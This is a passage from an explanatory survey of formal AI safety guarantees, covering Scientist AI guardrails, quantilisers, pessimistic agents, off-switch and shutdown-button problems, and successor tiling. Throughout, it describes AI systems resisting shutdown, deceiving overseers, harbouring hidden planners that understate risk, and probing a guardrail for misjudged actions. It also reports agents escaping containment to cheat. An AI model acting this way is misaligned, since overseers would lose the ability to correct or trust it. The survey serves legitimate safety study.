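For R, they imagine a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them, always in the dangerous direction. If one network in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of networks making all 10,000 errors would be 10^−20000. They say this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

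But a hidden planner would make the errors depend on one another. A network with the single rule "understate the risk whenever this chatbot is talking" makes all 10,000 errors at once. If that rule takes 40 yes-or-no choices to specify, about one random network in a trillion might contain it. That is rare, but vastly more common than 10^−20000, so a much smaller C would be enough to make it likely. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because nothing in training rewards danger. That is plausible, but training could still favour such a planner by accident if networks that plan also tend to be more accurate.

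They also expect signs of a hidden planner to appear, either in the Explainer's statements or in a pattern of wrong estimates that training penalises. But they concede that a network might encode beliefs that never appear in its statements. The theorem also measures danger by the posterior, so a predictor that misses a reaction between two chemicals can count as safe if the data contain no sign of that reaction.

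### Why companies build agents

Branwen's objection would apply even if a tool were perfectly safe. He argues that agents will be more useful than tools and will learn better. If a job involves 1,000 decisions and a person takes 30 seconds to approve each one, approval alone takes more than eight hours, so a company that skips it will usually finish first.

The argument about learning is that an agent can learn faster because it chooses what to find out next. Suppose a material cracks above a certain temperature, which could be any of 1,000 settings. A system that picks its own tests can halve the range each time and find the setting in 10 tests. Testing in random order would take about 670 on average. This advantage doesn't require much agency, since a tool can recommend each test and a technician can run it. The technician's time then limits how fast the tests can be done, which leads back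 to the economic argument.

*Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* quotes Karnofsky as writing that tools ought to be "our default picture of how AGI will work". Early chatbots fitted that picture fairly well, but the leading developers now deploy their models as agents that write and run software for hours with little supervision. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio described incidents from the months before September 2026 in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection.

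Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build the alternative. It started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September 2026 it announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). Its published work is mostly theory so far. The 2026 paper reports no trained Predictor, and it lists requirements for the program that sorts the data but doesn't give a finished algorithm. LawZero's research page also lists experiments in which existing language models could often identify which sentence researchers had disturbed in the models' internal activity. In July 2026 the chip company NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero planned to use to train and evaluate core components at scale.

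Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in 2026, called the demand for agents the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI. Bengio now believes the same Predictor can be the basis of a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt the design would be so solid in practice and expect it to arrive too late to matter.

A more immediate use is as a guardrail on other companies' agents. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to deploy a software patch and the Predictor forecasts the consequences. But an agent can search for actions that the Predictor misjudges. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in 10,000, an agent that tries 50,000 independent variants has a 99 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Bengio and colleagues leave such adversarial queries, and the safety of agents built around the Predictor, to future work. Blocking an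 action can also be dangerous, for example when the agent is landing a plane.

### What somebody could check

Several properties of a non-agent are much easier to check than friendliness:

| Property | Possible check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It can output only a probability or "noprediction" | A proof about the code | What people do with the answer |
| It has no memory of earlier questions | A proof about the code | Users can carry information between questions |
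| It trained only on a fixed set of data | An audit of the training records | Whether the data were complete and neutral |
| The scaffold withholds every answer above the risk limit | A proof about the scaffold | Whether the risk estimates are right |
| Dangerous predictors are rare | A search for dangerous ones | The search can refute the claim but not confirm it |

The proof in the fourth row would resemble the one about the heater, with the Predictor in place of the thermometer. If the Predictor understates a risk, the scaffold will follow its rule perfectly and release the answer. Checking the Predictor is harder than checking a thermometer, because people would most want its estimates when they have nothing better to compare them with.

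Even correct risk estimates for single answers don't limit the total risk. Suppose each answer raises the odds of a disaster by 1 per cent, which is below the limit for a single answer, and the increases compound. A disaster with initial odds of one in a million would have about a 2 per cent chance after 1,000 answers. Bengio and colleagues suggest a risk budget for the whole deployment, which the scaffold could enforce by adding up the estimates and stopping when the budget runs out. Somebody could prove that the scaffold always stops before its estimated total exceeds the budget, but no proof about the scaffold can show that the estimates are right.

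## Which optimisation algorithms come with a safety theorem?

A risk budget works only if somebody can estimate the risks. Quantilisers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 at MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), need no such estimate to limit the harm an AI can do. A quantiliser starts from a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as the things a person might do in the same job. It ranks these actions by its utility function and picks at random from the top fraction q, instead of looking for the best possible action.

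Suppose a delivery firm's drivers choose among 1,000 routes with equal probability. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks at random from the ten fastest. One route crosses a rotten bridge, which the AI hasn't been told about. Drivers would take that route on average once in 1,000 trips, but the quantiliser would take it once in ten if it is among the ten fastest. A maximiser would take it every time if it were the fastest, and might also find a route no driver would consider, such as one through a railway tunnel.

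To prove the general bound, let p(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser, and h(a) the harm it does, which is never negative. The proof takes two lines:

- Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q, because the quantiliser drops the lower-ranked actions and scales up the rest by 1/q.
- Therefore Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a)h(a).

If the trusted distribution has an expected harm of one in a million and q is 0.01, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most one in ten thousand. The proof holds for every possible h, so nobody has to define it. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), Taylor also proved that quantilising is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

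### How far the trusted distribution stretches

The theorem relies on the trusted distribution being safe. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to drawing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, which works as long as somebody can supply such a heap. The obvious way to get a trusted distribution is to copy human behaviour, but people's ordinary actions may have large effects that nobody notices. Suppose half of the trusted plans do 1,000 units of hidden good and the other half do 1,000 units of hidden harm, so their average net effect is zero. A quantiliser with q = 0.5 might choose only from the harmful half. The bound would allow this because the expected harm, ignoring the good, only doubles from 500 to 1,000.

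Carey (2019) showed in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that quantilising gives the best guarantee if hidden effects can be very bad but not very good. If they can be good or bad without limit, only plain imitation of the demonstrations guarantees anything. In *When to use quantilization*, he suggests that the second case fits a fully general, autonomous task, which is the kind of task people would give a powerful AI.

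The bound also weakens quickly when an AI makes a series of choices. Suppose a route has 20 junctions, drivers turn left or right at random, and exactly one sequence of turns leads to the bridge. Drivers reach it once in 2^20 trips, or about once in a million. A quantiliser with q = 0.5 that chooses separately at each junction can always take the turn it ranks higher. If those turns lead to the bridge, it gets there on every trip, even though drivers make each of those turns half the time. In general, n separate choices can multiply the expected harm by (1/q)^n. With q = 0.01, three choices can raise a one-in-a-million chance of harm to a certainty.

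The AI could instead make a single choice among complete plans, which keeps the factor at 1/q. But in a long task, nearly all the plans a person might follow are mediocre, so the top 1 per cent may be mediocre too. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* presents a many-step version in which an unknown penalty may apply at each step. It also gives a reasonably fast algorithm for this version. The method works only with a finite list of situations.

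Carey tried quantilisers on three video games with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, so a system that maximised its score leaned forward and fell over. The quantilisers learned from recordings of people playing, between 380 and 3,835 per game. They did better than the maximiser at what the designer wanted in all three games. Compared with imitating the people, they did substantially better in the hopping game, at q = 0.01, but somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only game for which the theorem gave a guarantee.

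*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, judges that weakening an AI's optimisation across the board would reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safeguard. It is more favourable to training that ignores outcomes beyond a short time horizon. How to train a quantiliser is also still an open problem, according to one contributor's comment on a newsletter from the research group Forethought.

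### An AI that expects the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with a safety guarantee that covers its whole lifetime. The agent assigns a probability to each of its world models. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, then picks the plan with the best worst-case performance across those models.

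Suppose an AI at a waterworks can keep the usual dose of a chemical or try a new one, and has three models of how the water will respond:

| Model | Belief | Reward from usual dose | Reward from new dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 25% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 5% | 0.5 | 0 |

With β = 0.9, the AI considers only A and B. The new dose has a worst case of 0.8, compared with 0.6 for the usual dose, so the AI tries the new one. With β = 0.96, it must also consider C, where the new dose is worth nothing, so it keeps to the usual dose.

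An agent this cautious would learn very little by itself, so it has a mentor, who might be a person. The agent hands the decision to the mentor when its own worst case is zero, or when it thinks the mentor might do much better. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the agent asks for help less and less often.

Their safety theorem concerns any event that has never happened before, such as poisoning the town. Imagine a twin of the real world that is identical until the event happens, after which the reward is zero forever. Until then, every observation fits the twin exactly as well as it fits the real world, so the evidence can't count against the twin alone. If β is high enough to keep the twin under consideration, any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero. The agent then either picks another plan or asks the mentor.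 If w is the agent's initial belief in the twin, then

probability that the agent never causes the event first ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w

For example, if w is one in a million and the designers will accept a 1 per cent risk over the agent's lifetime, β has to be 0.99999999. The designers don't need to describe the event or even think of it, which is a great advantage over any method that starts from a list of harms, such as the guardrail on Scientist AI. But the event must be simple enough for one of the agent's models to detect.

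The proof assumes that the real world is somewhere on the list of models. A list long enough to make that believable is far too long for any computer to work through, and Cohen and Hutter say they have no tractable algorithm for a powerful agent. The guarantee also depends on what the mentor has done. If the mentor once spills chlorine into the river, a chlorine spill is no longer unprecedented, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent won't cause another.

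A pessimistic agent that avoids every kind of unprecedented event would also avoid good ones, so it would leave the first cure for a disease to its mentor. It can still outperform the mentor by making better use of familiar actions. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between two actions by flipping a coin, and the agent learns to favour the action that yields more reward.

### Why an unsure robot leaves its switch alone

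A mentor can only help an agent that has an incentive to accept help. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot has an incentive to let a person switch it off. The robot tries to maximise the person's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. It can bypass the switch and act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to decide.

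Suppose the robot is about to cut down a tree in its owner's garden. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that she would gain 10 from the extra light, and a 20 per cent chance that she would lose 20 because her grandfather planted the tree. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits for her decision, and she allows the plan only when she would gain, the average is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot therefore waits, without needing a special rule about off switches.

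The theorem is that waiting is never worse if the person chooses rationally, and is strictly better if the robot is also unsure whether the action is good or bad. This is because the person will allow a good action and stop a bad one. A power cut differs because it would stop good plans as often as bad ones.

If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability r, waiting is worth

8 × (1 − r) − 4 × r = 8 − 12r

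which beats acting at once only if she is wrong less than a third of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery. It knows quite well what it should do, and nobody would want it to obey a toddler with a big red button.

If the programmers forget about sentimental value, the robot is certain that felling the tree is worth 10. Waiting is then worth 10 × (1 − r), which is below 10 even if the owner errs only once in a thousand decisions, so the robot disables its switch. The true odds haven't changed, so the owner gets an average of 4 instead of nearly 8. The design's safety depended on the robot's uncertainty, and the mistaken prior removed that uncertainty in the case where the robot was wrong. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same danger, of a robot that is too certain what an irrational person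 wants.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, analysed a similar failure in a game where an AI learns what a person wants from the person's instructions. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. One AI in ten has a sign error in its code and computes the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. The result is 2 or 54, both more than 1, so the AI takes the risky action whatever it learns about θ, and it ignores an order to shut down for the same reason. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5 per cent of games, and the person then loses 50, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the person loses on average. Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problem.

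Carey then gave the AI a hard-coded rule to obey shutdown orders. This let the person order the safe action and shut the AI down if it disobeyed, for an average of 0.9. But when Carey let the AI take a route that avoided the button, the faulty version took it. He concluded that a shutdown mechanism should depend on one small module, simple enough for people to verify, and that the rest of the AI should have no reason to get around it even if the AI's prior and rewards are wrong. The off-switch theorem guarantees the second property only if the prior and rewards are right.

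Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also point out that in their game the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from the switch. With another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

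Behaviour can also be a poor guide to people's wishes. Suppose one kind of guest wants only tea, another is equally happy with tea or coffee, and a robot assigns them equal probability. If the guest takes tea, the robot should raise its probability that the guest wants only tea to two thirds and no further, however rational the guest is. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a general ceiling on the robot's confidence when all of one goal's best actions are also best for another goal.

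### The price of a shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had already warned that doubt about goals would not be enough. An AI told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and experiment to find out. It would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. Soares and colleagues call an AI corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it. As a small test case, they asked for a utility function that meets five conditions:

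1. The AI shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. Any AI it builds also obeys the button.
5. Otherwise, it does its normal job.

The obvious approach is to reward the AI for its work if nobody presses the button and for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues proved that too small a shutdown reward gives the AI a reason to prevent the press, and too large a reward gives it a reason to cause one. Suppose a factory AI's normal work is worth 10, and there is a 40 per cent chance that its programmers will press the button. It can reassure them falsely, which cuts the chance to 10 per cent, or alarm them, which raises it to 90 per cent. Either trick reduces the value of its work to 9. The AI's expected utility is then:

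| Shutdown reward | Work normally | Reassure | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | **8.0** | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 15 | **12.0** | 9.6 | 14.4 |

Honest work, in bold, is the best option only in the middle row, where shutting down is worth as much as carrying on. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) suggested making an AI indifferent in this way. In its scenario, someone holds a detonator in case the AI turns against people, and an AI that minded being blown up would seize the detonator.

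An indifferent AI also has no reason to keep the button. If the factory AI could raise the value of its work from 10 to 10.1 by taking the button apart and using the pieces, it would. Carey found this weakness in his own version of the game, where the AI was safe if avoiding the button slightly lowered its payoff but dangerous if avoiding the button slightly raised it. Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all five conditions.

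A theorem by Elliott Thornley explains why the shutdown problem is so hard to solve. Its assumptions, set out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), include that the AI's preferences are transitive, that they don't depend on what other options are available, and that the AI plans by reasoning backwards from the end. Such an AI acts on its preferences between what it expects if its shutdown button is pressed and what it expects if it isn't. It will prevent shutdown if it prefers to keep running, and cause shutdown if it prefers to stop. Many AIs would expect to achieve more by running.

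Thornley's way out is to give the AI no preference between lives of different lengths. It would still have preferences between lives of the same length. Suppose a delivery robot might run until noon or until evening:

| Plan | Parcels if it stops at noon | Parcels if it stops in the evening | Chance of stopping at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just deliver | 3 | 10 | 50% |
| Guard the switch first | 2 | 9 | 10% |

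An ordinary maximiser guards the switch because doing so raises its average deliveries from 6.5 parcels to 8.3. Thornley's robot compares its options separately for the case where it runs until noon and the case where it runs until evening. Guarding the switch means one fewer parcel in both cases, so the robot makes its deliveries without guarding it. In 2025 Thornley proved that, under some further conditions, an agent of this type ignores the probability of each lifespan when it chooses a plan.

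In 2024 Thornley and colleagues tested a way to train such agents on small boards, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to delay its shutdown. They rewarded the agent for the share of available coins it collected, and cut the reward when it kept choosing the same game length. The trained agents collected coins well and chose between short and long games almost at random. These results are encouraging, but they are not a proof, and such a simple board gives an agent few opportunities to scheme.

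Thornley's robot would dismantle the switch if doing so let it carry one more parcel whether it stopped at noon or in the evening. The guarantee therefore holds only if resisting shutdown has some downside for the robot. It also requires the robot to keep the gaps in its preferences, and Wentworth and Lorell's pizza contract gives a reason to doubt that it would.

### Five scores in order of importance

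*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an AI five scores. In order of importance, they reward it for waiting for a person's decision, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing its job. The weights are far enough apart that success at the job can't make up for a failure on any of the other four.

Nayebi proves that with suitable weights, the best policy in a single round waits for permission, keeps the switch usable, tells the truth, has the least possible side effects and, subject to all that, does the job as well as it can. Suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the job score lies between −1 and 1. An AI that waits gains 1 on the score weighted 10, and one that acts without permission loses 1, a difference of 20 after weighting. Acting could gain at most 19, made up of 12 for truthfulness,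 5 for avoiding side effects and 2 for the job. Waiting leaves the switch as it was, so acting can't improve that score. The AI therefore always waits.

Nayebi's AI waits because the weights favour waiting, whatever it believes about the person. This avoids some of the problems with the off-switch game. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2024) showed that giving the person more information can make a robot less willing to wait. However, somebody has to approve every action Nayebi's AI takes, which is slow.

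The biggest assumption is that the scores measure what their names suggest. Soares and colleagues had already argued that penalties for deception reward an AI for finding some exotic way to mislead people that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compared such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. Nayebi's ranking ensures that the AI never trades honesty for results, but the honesty score could still miss some lies. He accepts this, and says what remains is the ordinary machine-learning problem of training accurate scores.

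Nayebi does prove a version for scores with errors. Let ε be the AI's shortfall in planning plus four times the largest error in its total score. With the weights above and a suitable value for the smallest side effect that counts, the chance of a safety failure in one round is at most 3.2 × ε. If the shortfall and the error are both 0.001, the bound is 1.6 per cent. But the error must be that small in every possible situation, including untested ones, and a low average error on a test set doesn't establish that. He also extends the guarantee to many rounds and to AIs that build other AIs.

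Even a perfectly corrigible AI need not be friendly. Nayebi proves that an AI can satisfy the shutdown conditions and still do harm on average, or violate them and still do good on average. His design benefits people on average if, among other things, the person overseeing it always switches it off when that is better in expectation. This condition is hard for a person to meet when the AI is more capable than people.

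### Learning in a world with traps

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme aims for a general mathematical theory of learning agents from which safety guarantees would follow. A typical result is a bound on regret, which is how much less reward an agent gets than it would under the best available policy. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, once supported the programme.

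Regret is hard to bound when some mistakes are permanent. Suppose an agent faces two unmarked buttons, one of which starts a useful machine while the other destroys it. The agent can learn which is which only by pressing one, so on its own it has at best an even chance of choosing correctly. Cohen and Hutter note that Kosoy proved a regret bound in 2019 for worlds with such traps by giving the agent a mentor. The bound requires that the mentor avoid the traps and sometimes choose the best action, and that the agent's finite list of world models include the true one. Cohen and Hutter allow a far richer class of worlds, but their results cover only what happens in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes.

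Much of Kosoy's later work, partly with Alexander Appel, is on infra-Bayesianism, which tries to relax the requirement for a true model. A hypothesis may describe only part of the world. For example, it might specify that a bridge carries 30 tons but not what traffic will cross it. The agent then plans for the worst traffic. The proofs assume only that some hypothesis is right about the part it describes, which is much easier to believe than a complete model of the world. But a hypothesis that leaves out more also guarantees less, because the agent has to prepare for more bad cases.

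### What each theorem costs

| Design | What it guarantees | Main assumption | Cost in capability | Use at scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiliser | Expected harm at most 1/q times the trusted distribution's | The trusted distribution is safe, and separate choices are few | Stays near what people already do | Not in this form |
| Pessimistic agent | A small lifetime risk of causing a given new event first | The true world is among its models, and the mentor is safe | Avoids good novelties and needs impossible amounts of computing | None |
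| Off-switch game | The AI prefers to leave its switch working | Its beliefs about a fairly rational person are correct | Extra doubt makes it less useful | None |
| Gaps in preferences | The AI won't pay to change when it shuts down | It has the gaps and keeps them | It may neglect useful ways to keep running | None, only small tests |
| Nayebi's five scores | The AI waits, tells the truth and keeps the switch usable | The scores are accurate everywhere | Somebody approves every action | None |
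| Kosoy's agent with a mentor | Limited regret despite traps | A finite list of models includes the true one, and the mentor avoids traps | It needs a good mentor while it learns | None |

The closest method to a quantiliser in common use is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and a scoring program picks one. A bad answer can be picked only if the model wrote it, so its probability is at most n times what it would be in a single attempt. This is the quantiliser's bound with q = 1/n and the model itself as the trusted distribution. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million attempts, picking the best of 16 raises the risk to at most 16 in a million. If the model works as an agent and the program picks the best of 16 at every step, the factor after five steps is 16^5, or just over a million, so the bound on a one-in-a-million risk exceeds 1 and guarantees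 nothing. Leading models now take far more than five steps to finish a job.

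## Can an AI prove that its successor will keep its goals?

The theorems about quantilisers, pessimistic agents and shutdown buttons each describe one fixed algorithm. A quantiliser imitates what a person might do at work, which could include writing a program that maximises some score. If the quantiliser hands its job to that program, the limit on expected harm no longer applies. A guarantee about the first version is of little use unless it also covers whatever that version becomes or builds. Otherwise each change brings a new risk, and the risks add up as in Yudkowsky's calculation about repeated self-modification.

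Yudkowsky, quoted on Goertzel's blog in posts around *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (2010), hoped to prove that an AI "will try to maximize this goal function given its beliefs" and will preserve this whole property, including the part about preserving it, when it modifies itself. The theorem would cover only the AI's reasoning inside the computer, not what happens in the physical world. Even that is difficult to prove, because an AI can't simulate a successor that thinks faster or better than it does. *Embedded Agency* treats an agent's future self as another part of its surroundings, so the agent is in much the same position as people who build an AI cleverer than themselves.

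### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed an AI that changes its code when, and only when, it has proved that switching now has a higher expected utility than continuing with the current code. It starts with two programs. One does the machine's work by any ordinary method, and the other searches for changes to the code and proofs about them. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, what the designers know about the surroundings, and the utility function, which takes computing time into account. The new code may replace almost everything, including the proof searcher.

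Suppose such a machine runs a factory. It has 1,000 hours left and earns 10 points an hour. A certain change would immediately raise this to 12 points an hour, for a total of 12,000 points instead of 10,000, but it would also delete the proof searcher. If the searcher would otherwise find a change after 100 hours that earns 20 points an hour, keeping the searcher would earn 100 × 10 + 900 × 20 = 19,000 points. So if its axioms are true, the machine can't prove that the first change is worth making. The comparison counts every change the searcher might find later, which is how Schmidhuber proved that any change the machine does make is better than waiting for another.

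Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to ignore any change it can't prove is an improvement. Schmidhuber thought this wasn't a concern, since people couldn't do much with an unprovable improvement either. That seems wrong, because programmers adopt improvements every day based on tests. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) points out that a system which accepts only proved improvements never accepts a bad change but misses infinitely many good ones.

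The new code may also act on proofs. To show that switching to it is useful, the machine has to show that acting on those proofs will turn out well. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this hard.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory, meaning a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them, and suppose that T includes ordinary arithmetic. Write □C for "T proves C". Löb's theorem is:

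if T proves (□C → C), then T proves C

T can prove "if C has a proof, then C is true" only for those claims C that it can already prove, though one would expect a reasonable theory to prove this statement for every claim.

The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "if T proves S, then C is true". Gödel showed how to write such sentences in arithmetic. Assume that T proves □C → C. Then:

1. If T proves S, it also proves that it proves S. Together with what S states, this gives a proof of C. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves □S → □C.
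2. T proves □C → C by assumption, so it proves □S → C.
3. That is exactly what S states, so T has proved S.
4. T can check its own proof of S, so it proves □S.
5. From steps 2 and 4, T proves C.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where C is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. "If 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1" amounts to "T is consistent." A theory that proves its own consistency therefore proves 0 = 1, and so can prove anything.

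### A dam controller and its successor

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed what this means for an AI choosing a successor. They studied "tiling" agents, which approve successors that share their key properties, so the same pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose version 1 of an AI controls a dam, and opens a gate only if T proves that the town below will stay dry. Version 2 follows the same rule but finds proofs a hundred times faster, so version 1 can't work out in advance which gates version 2 will open. The natural argument for switching version 2 on has three lines:

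1. Version 2 will open a gate only if T proves that the town will stay dry.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So the town will stay dry whichever gates version 2 opens.

Version 1 can establish the first line by reading version 2's code. To establish the second, T has to prove □C → C for every claim C of the form "if this gate opens at this time, the town will stay dry". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove all of those claims, including the false ones about gates that would flood the town. So either version 1 can't complete the argument, or it relies on a theory that proves falsehoods. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, arises even if version 2 is an exact copy of version 1.

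The problem also arises outside arithmetic. Researchers use logics of knowledge and belief to model agents in game theory and computer science. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of this kind become inconsistent for the same reason once they allow self-referential sentences, and it proposes two that avoid this.

### Weaker and weaker successors

A person who accepts T's axioms has no trouble with line 2, because they can reason from outside T. An AI can do the same if its own theory is stronger than its successor's. Let T₀ be an ordinary theory, T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, and T₂ be T₁ plus the same axiom about T₁.

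| Version | Acts on proofs in | Can approve a successor that uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T₂ | T₁ or T₀ |
| 2 | T₁ | T₀ |
| 3 | T₀ | None of these theories |

Each version can complete the argument about the next one, but version 3 can't approve a successor of this type. Each version accepts fewer proofs than the one before, even though later versions are supposed to be cleverer. An AI that expects to rewrite itself a million times would have to start with a million extra layers. It could instead start with a theory that includes every finite number of layers and choose the length of the chain of successors later, but the chain would still end.

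Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial fixes. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to their work, two of their constructions give an endless sequence of agents in which each agent can justify switching on the next and no agent's theory falls below a set strength.

One construction makes each version's trust in its successor conditional. It starts by numbering all possible proofs in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. The theory of version n has an extra axiom that if none of the first n proofs leads to a contradiction, then whatever the theory of version n + 1 proves is true. Version n checks those n proofs, finds no contradiction and approves version n + 1. This avoids Löb's theorem because no version can prove that the condition will hold for every n, but it also means that no version can prove in advance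 that the whole chain is trustworthy. A search for contradictions in set theory is also an odd basis for people's safety.

### Leaving part of the machine alone

*Paradoxes of rational agency* also suggests letting the second agent think but not act. Version 2 of the dam controller would send each proof to version 1, which would check the proof and open the gate itself. Version 1 then doesn't need line 2, because it has an actual proof about this particular gate. This is the same as pairing a small trusted proof checker with a search that nobody has to trust. An AI that modifies itself would have to be barred from changing some of its own code.

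The drawback is that the checker and the axioms never change, so any mistakes the designers made in them remain. Version 1 also has to check a proof before every action, which could be slow, although checking a proof is usually much faster than finding one.

In *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025), each version proves that safety proofs will exist, instead of proving safety directly. For the dam, that is roughly line 1 without line 3. People who trust T can add line 2 themselves and conclude that the town will stay dry, so no version has to show that its own theory can be trusted. Payor credits the idea to someone who suggested it 13 years earlier.

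Goertzel's design GOLEM also relies on fixed parts. He calls a system "steadfast" if it keeps pursuing the same goals over a long time, and he separates building a steadfast system from giving it a good goal. In GOLEM, a goal evaluator outside the AI scores possible futures. The AI searches for better versions of its working program and most of its other parts, and picks the ones it expects to score highest. The program that manages this search is fixed, and so is the test of how well the AI would have predicted past events. The goal includes keeping this arrangement.

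Goertzel conjectured that someone could prove GOLEM steadfast if its evaluator works correctly and nobody tampers with the hardware, but he didn't finish a proof. A friend of his compared the evaluator to a traditional Chinese parent who keeps reminding a child of its original goals. If the evaluator also has to improve, it may need an evaluator of its own, which Goertzel calls the Chinese grandparent. This series of evaluators has to end somewhere.

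He suspected that preserving a formally defined goal is not very hard if the AI can't rewrite everything. He thought the harder problem was updating the goal as the world changes while keeping its original spirit.

### Trusting a successor without proof

An agent that acts on probabilities doesn't have to prove line 2. It can be 99.9 per cent sure that a proof in T about a gate is right, and weigh the remaining doubt against the risk of leaving the gate shut. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to such agents. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit him with this but note that he didn't prove that any such agent would tile.

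It is also hard to say what probability an agent should give to a mathematical claim it hasn't had time to settle. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed logical induction, which treats probabilities as prices in a market. A ticket pays £1 if a claim turns out to be true, so a price of 60p means a probability of 60 per cent. The prices count as reasonable if no trader with a limited budget and a strategy that can be computed fairly quickly can make unlimited profits from them. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can set such prices.

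They also proved that the algorithm learns to trust its own future judgement. Suppose it expects next month's price for a claim to be either 90p or 30p, with equal probability, an average of 60p. If today's price were only 50p, a trader could buy now, sell next month and make an average profit of 10p. A trader who could keep doing this would make unlimited profits, so the algorithm must eventually learn to set today's price close to 60p. The algorithm can therefore accept its future self's conclusions without knowing the reasons for them.

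But the theorem gives no useful limit on how long this learning takes, and the algorithm is far too slow to run on anything of interest. The result is also about beliefs, not goals, and it covers one algorithm over time, not a successor with a different design. Abram Demski has been working on this last limitation. He models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and progress in AI as another, and asks when the first should trust the second, according to *Abram Demski*, his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

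Demski and colleagues sketch tiling results in which an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to change how its future self decides, if it expects that self to choose what it would want. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated follow-up, relaxes one of the assumptions by letting the agent be slightly wrong about its future choices. The error doesn't grow as it carries over, so an agent that is wrong by at most 0.5 units of utility might expect to gain at most 0.5 by modifying itself. The argument works only if the error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns, which the paper doesn't guarantee.

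Some researchers have moved on from the logical version of the problem. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *seeking collaborators* writes of having "lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling" because the probabilistic results seem strong enough. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise abandons exact self-verification and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

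The obstacle therefore seems to block one naive form of the proof, in which an AI must prove, within its own theory, that its successor will be right whenever it acts on a proof in that theory that nobody else has checked. An AI can avoid the problem by checking each proof itself or by settling for a high probability instead of certainty. Yudkowsky's early view that preserving a goal would be relatively straightforward was still too optimistic, because nobody has turned any of these methods into a proof about a capable AI that can rewrite itself freely.

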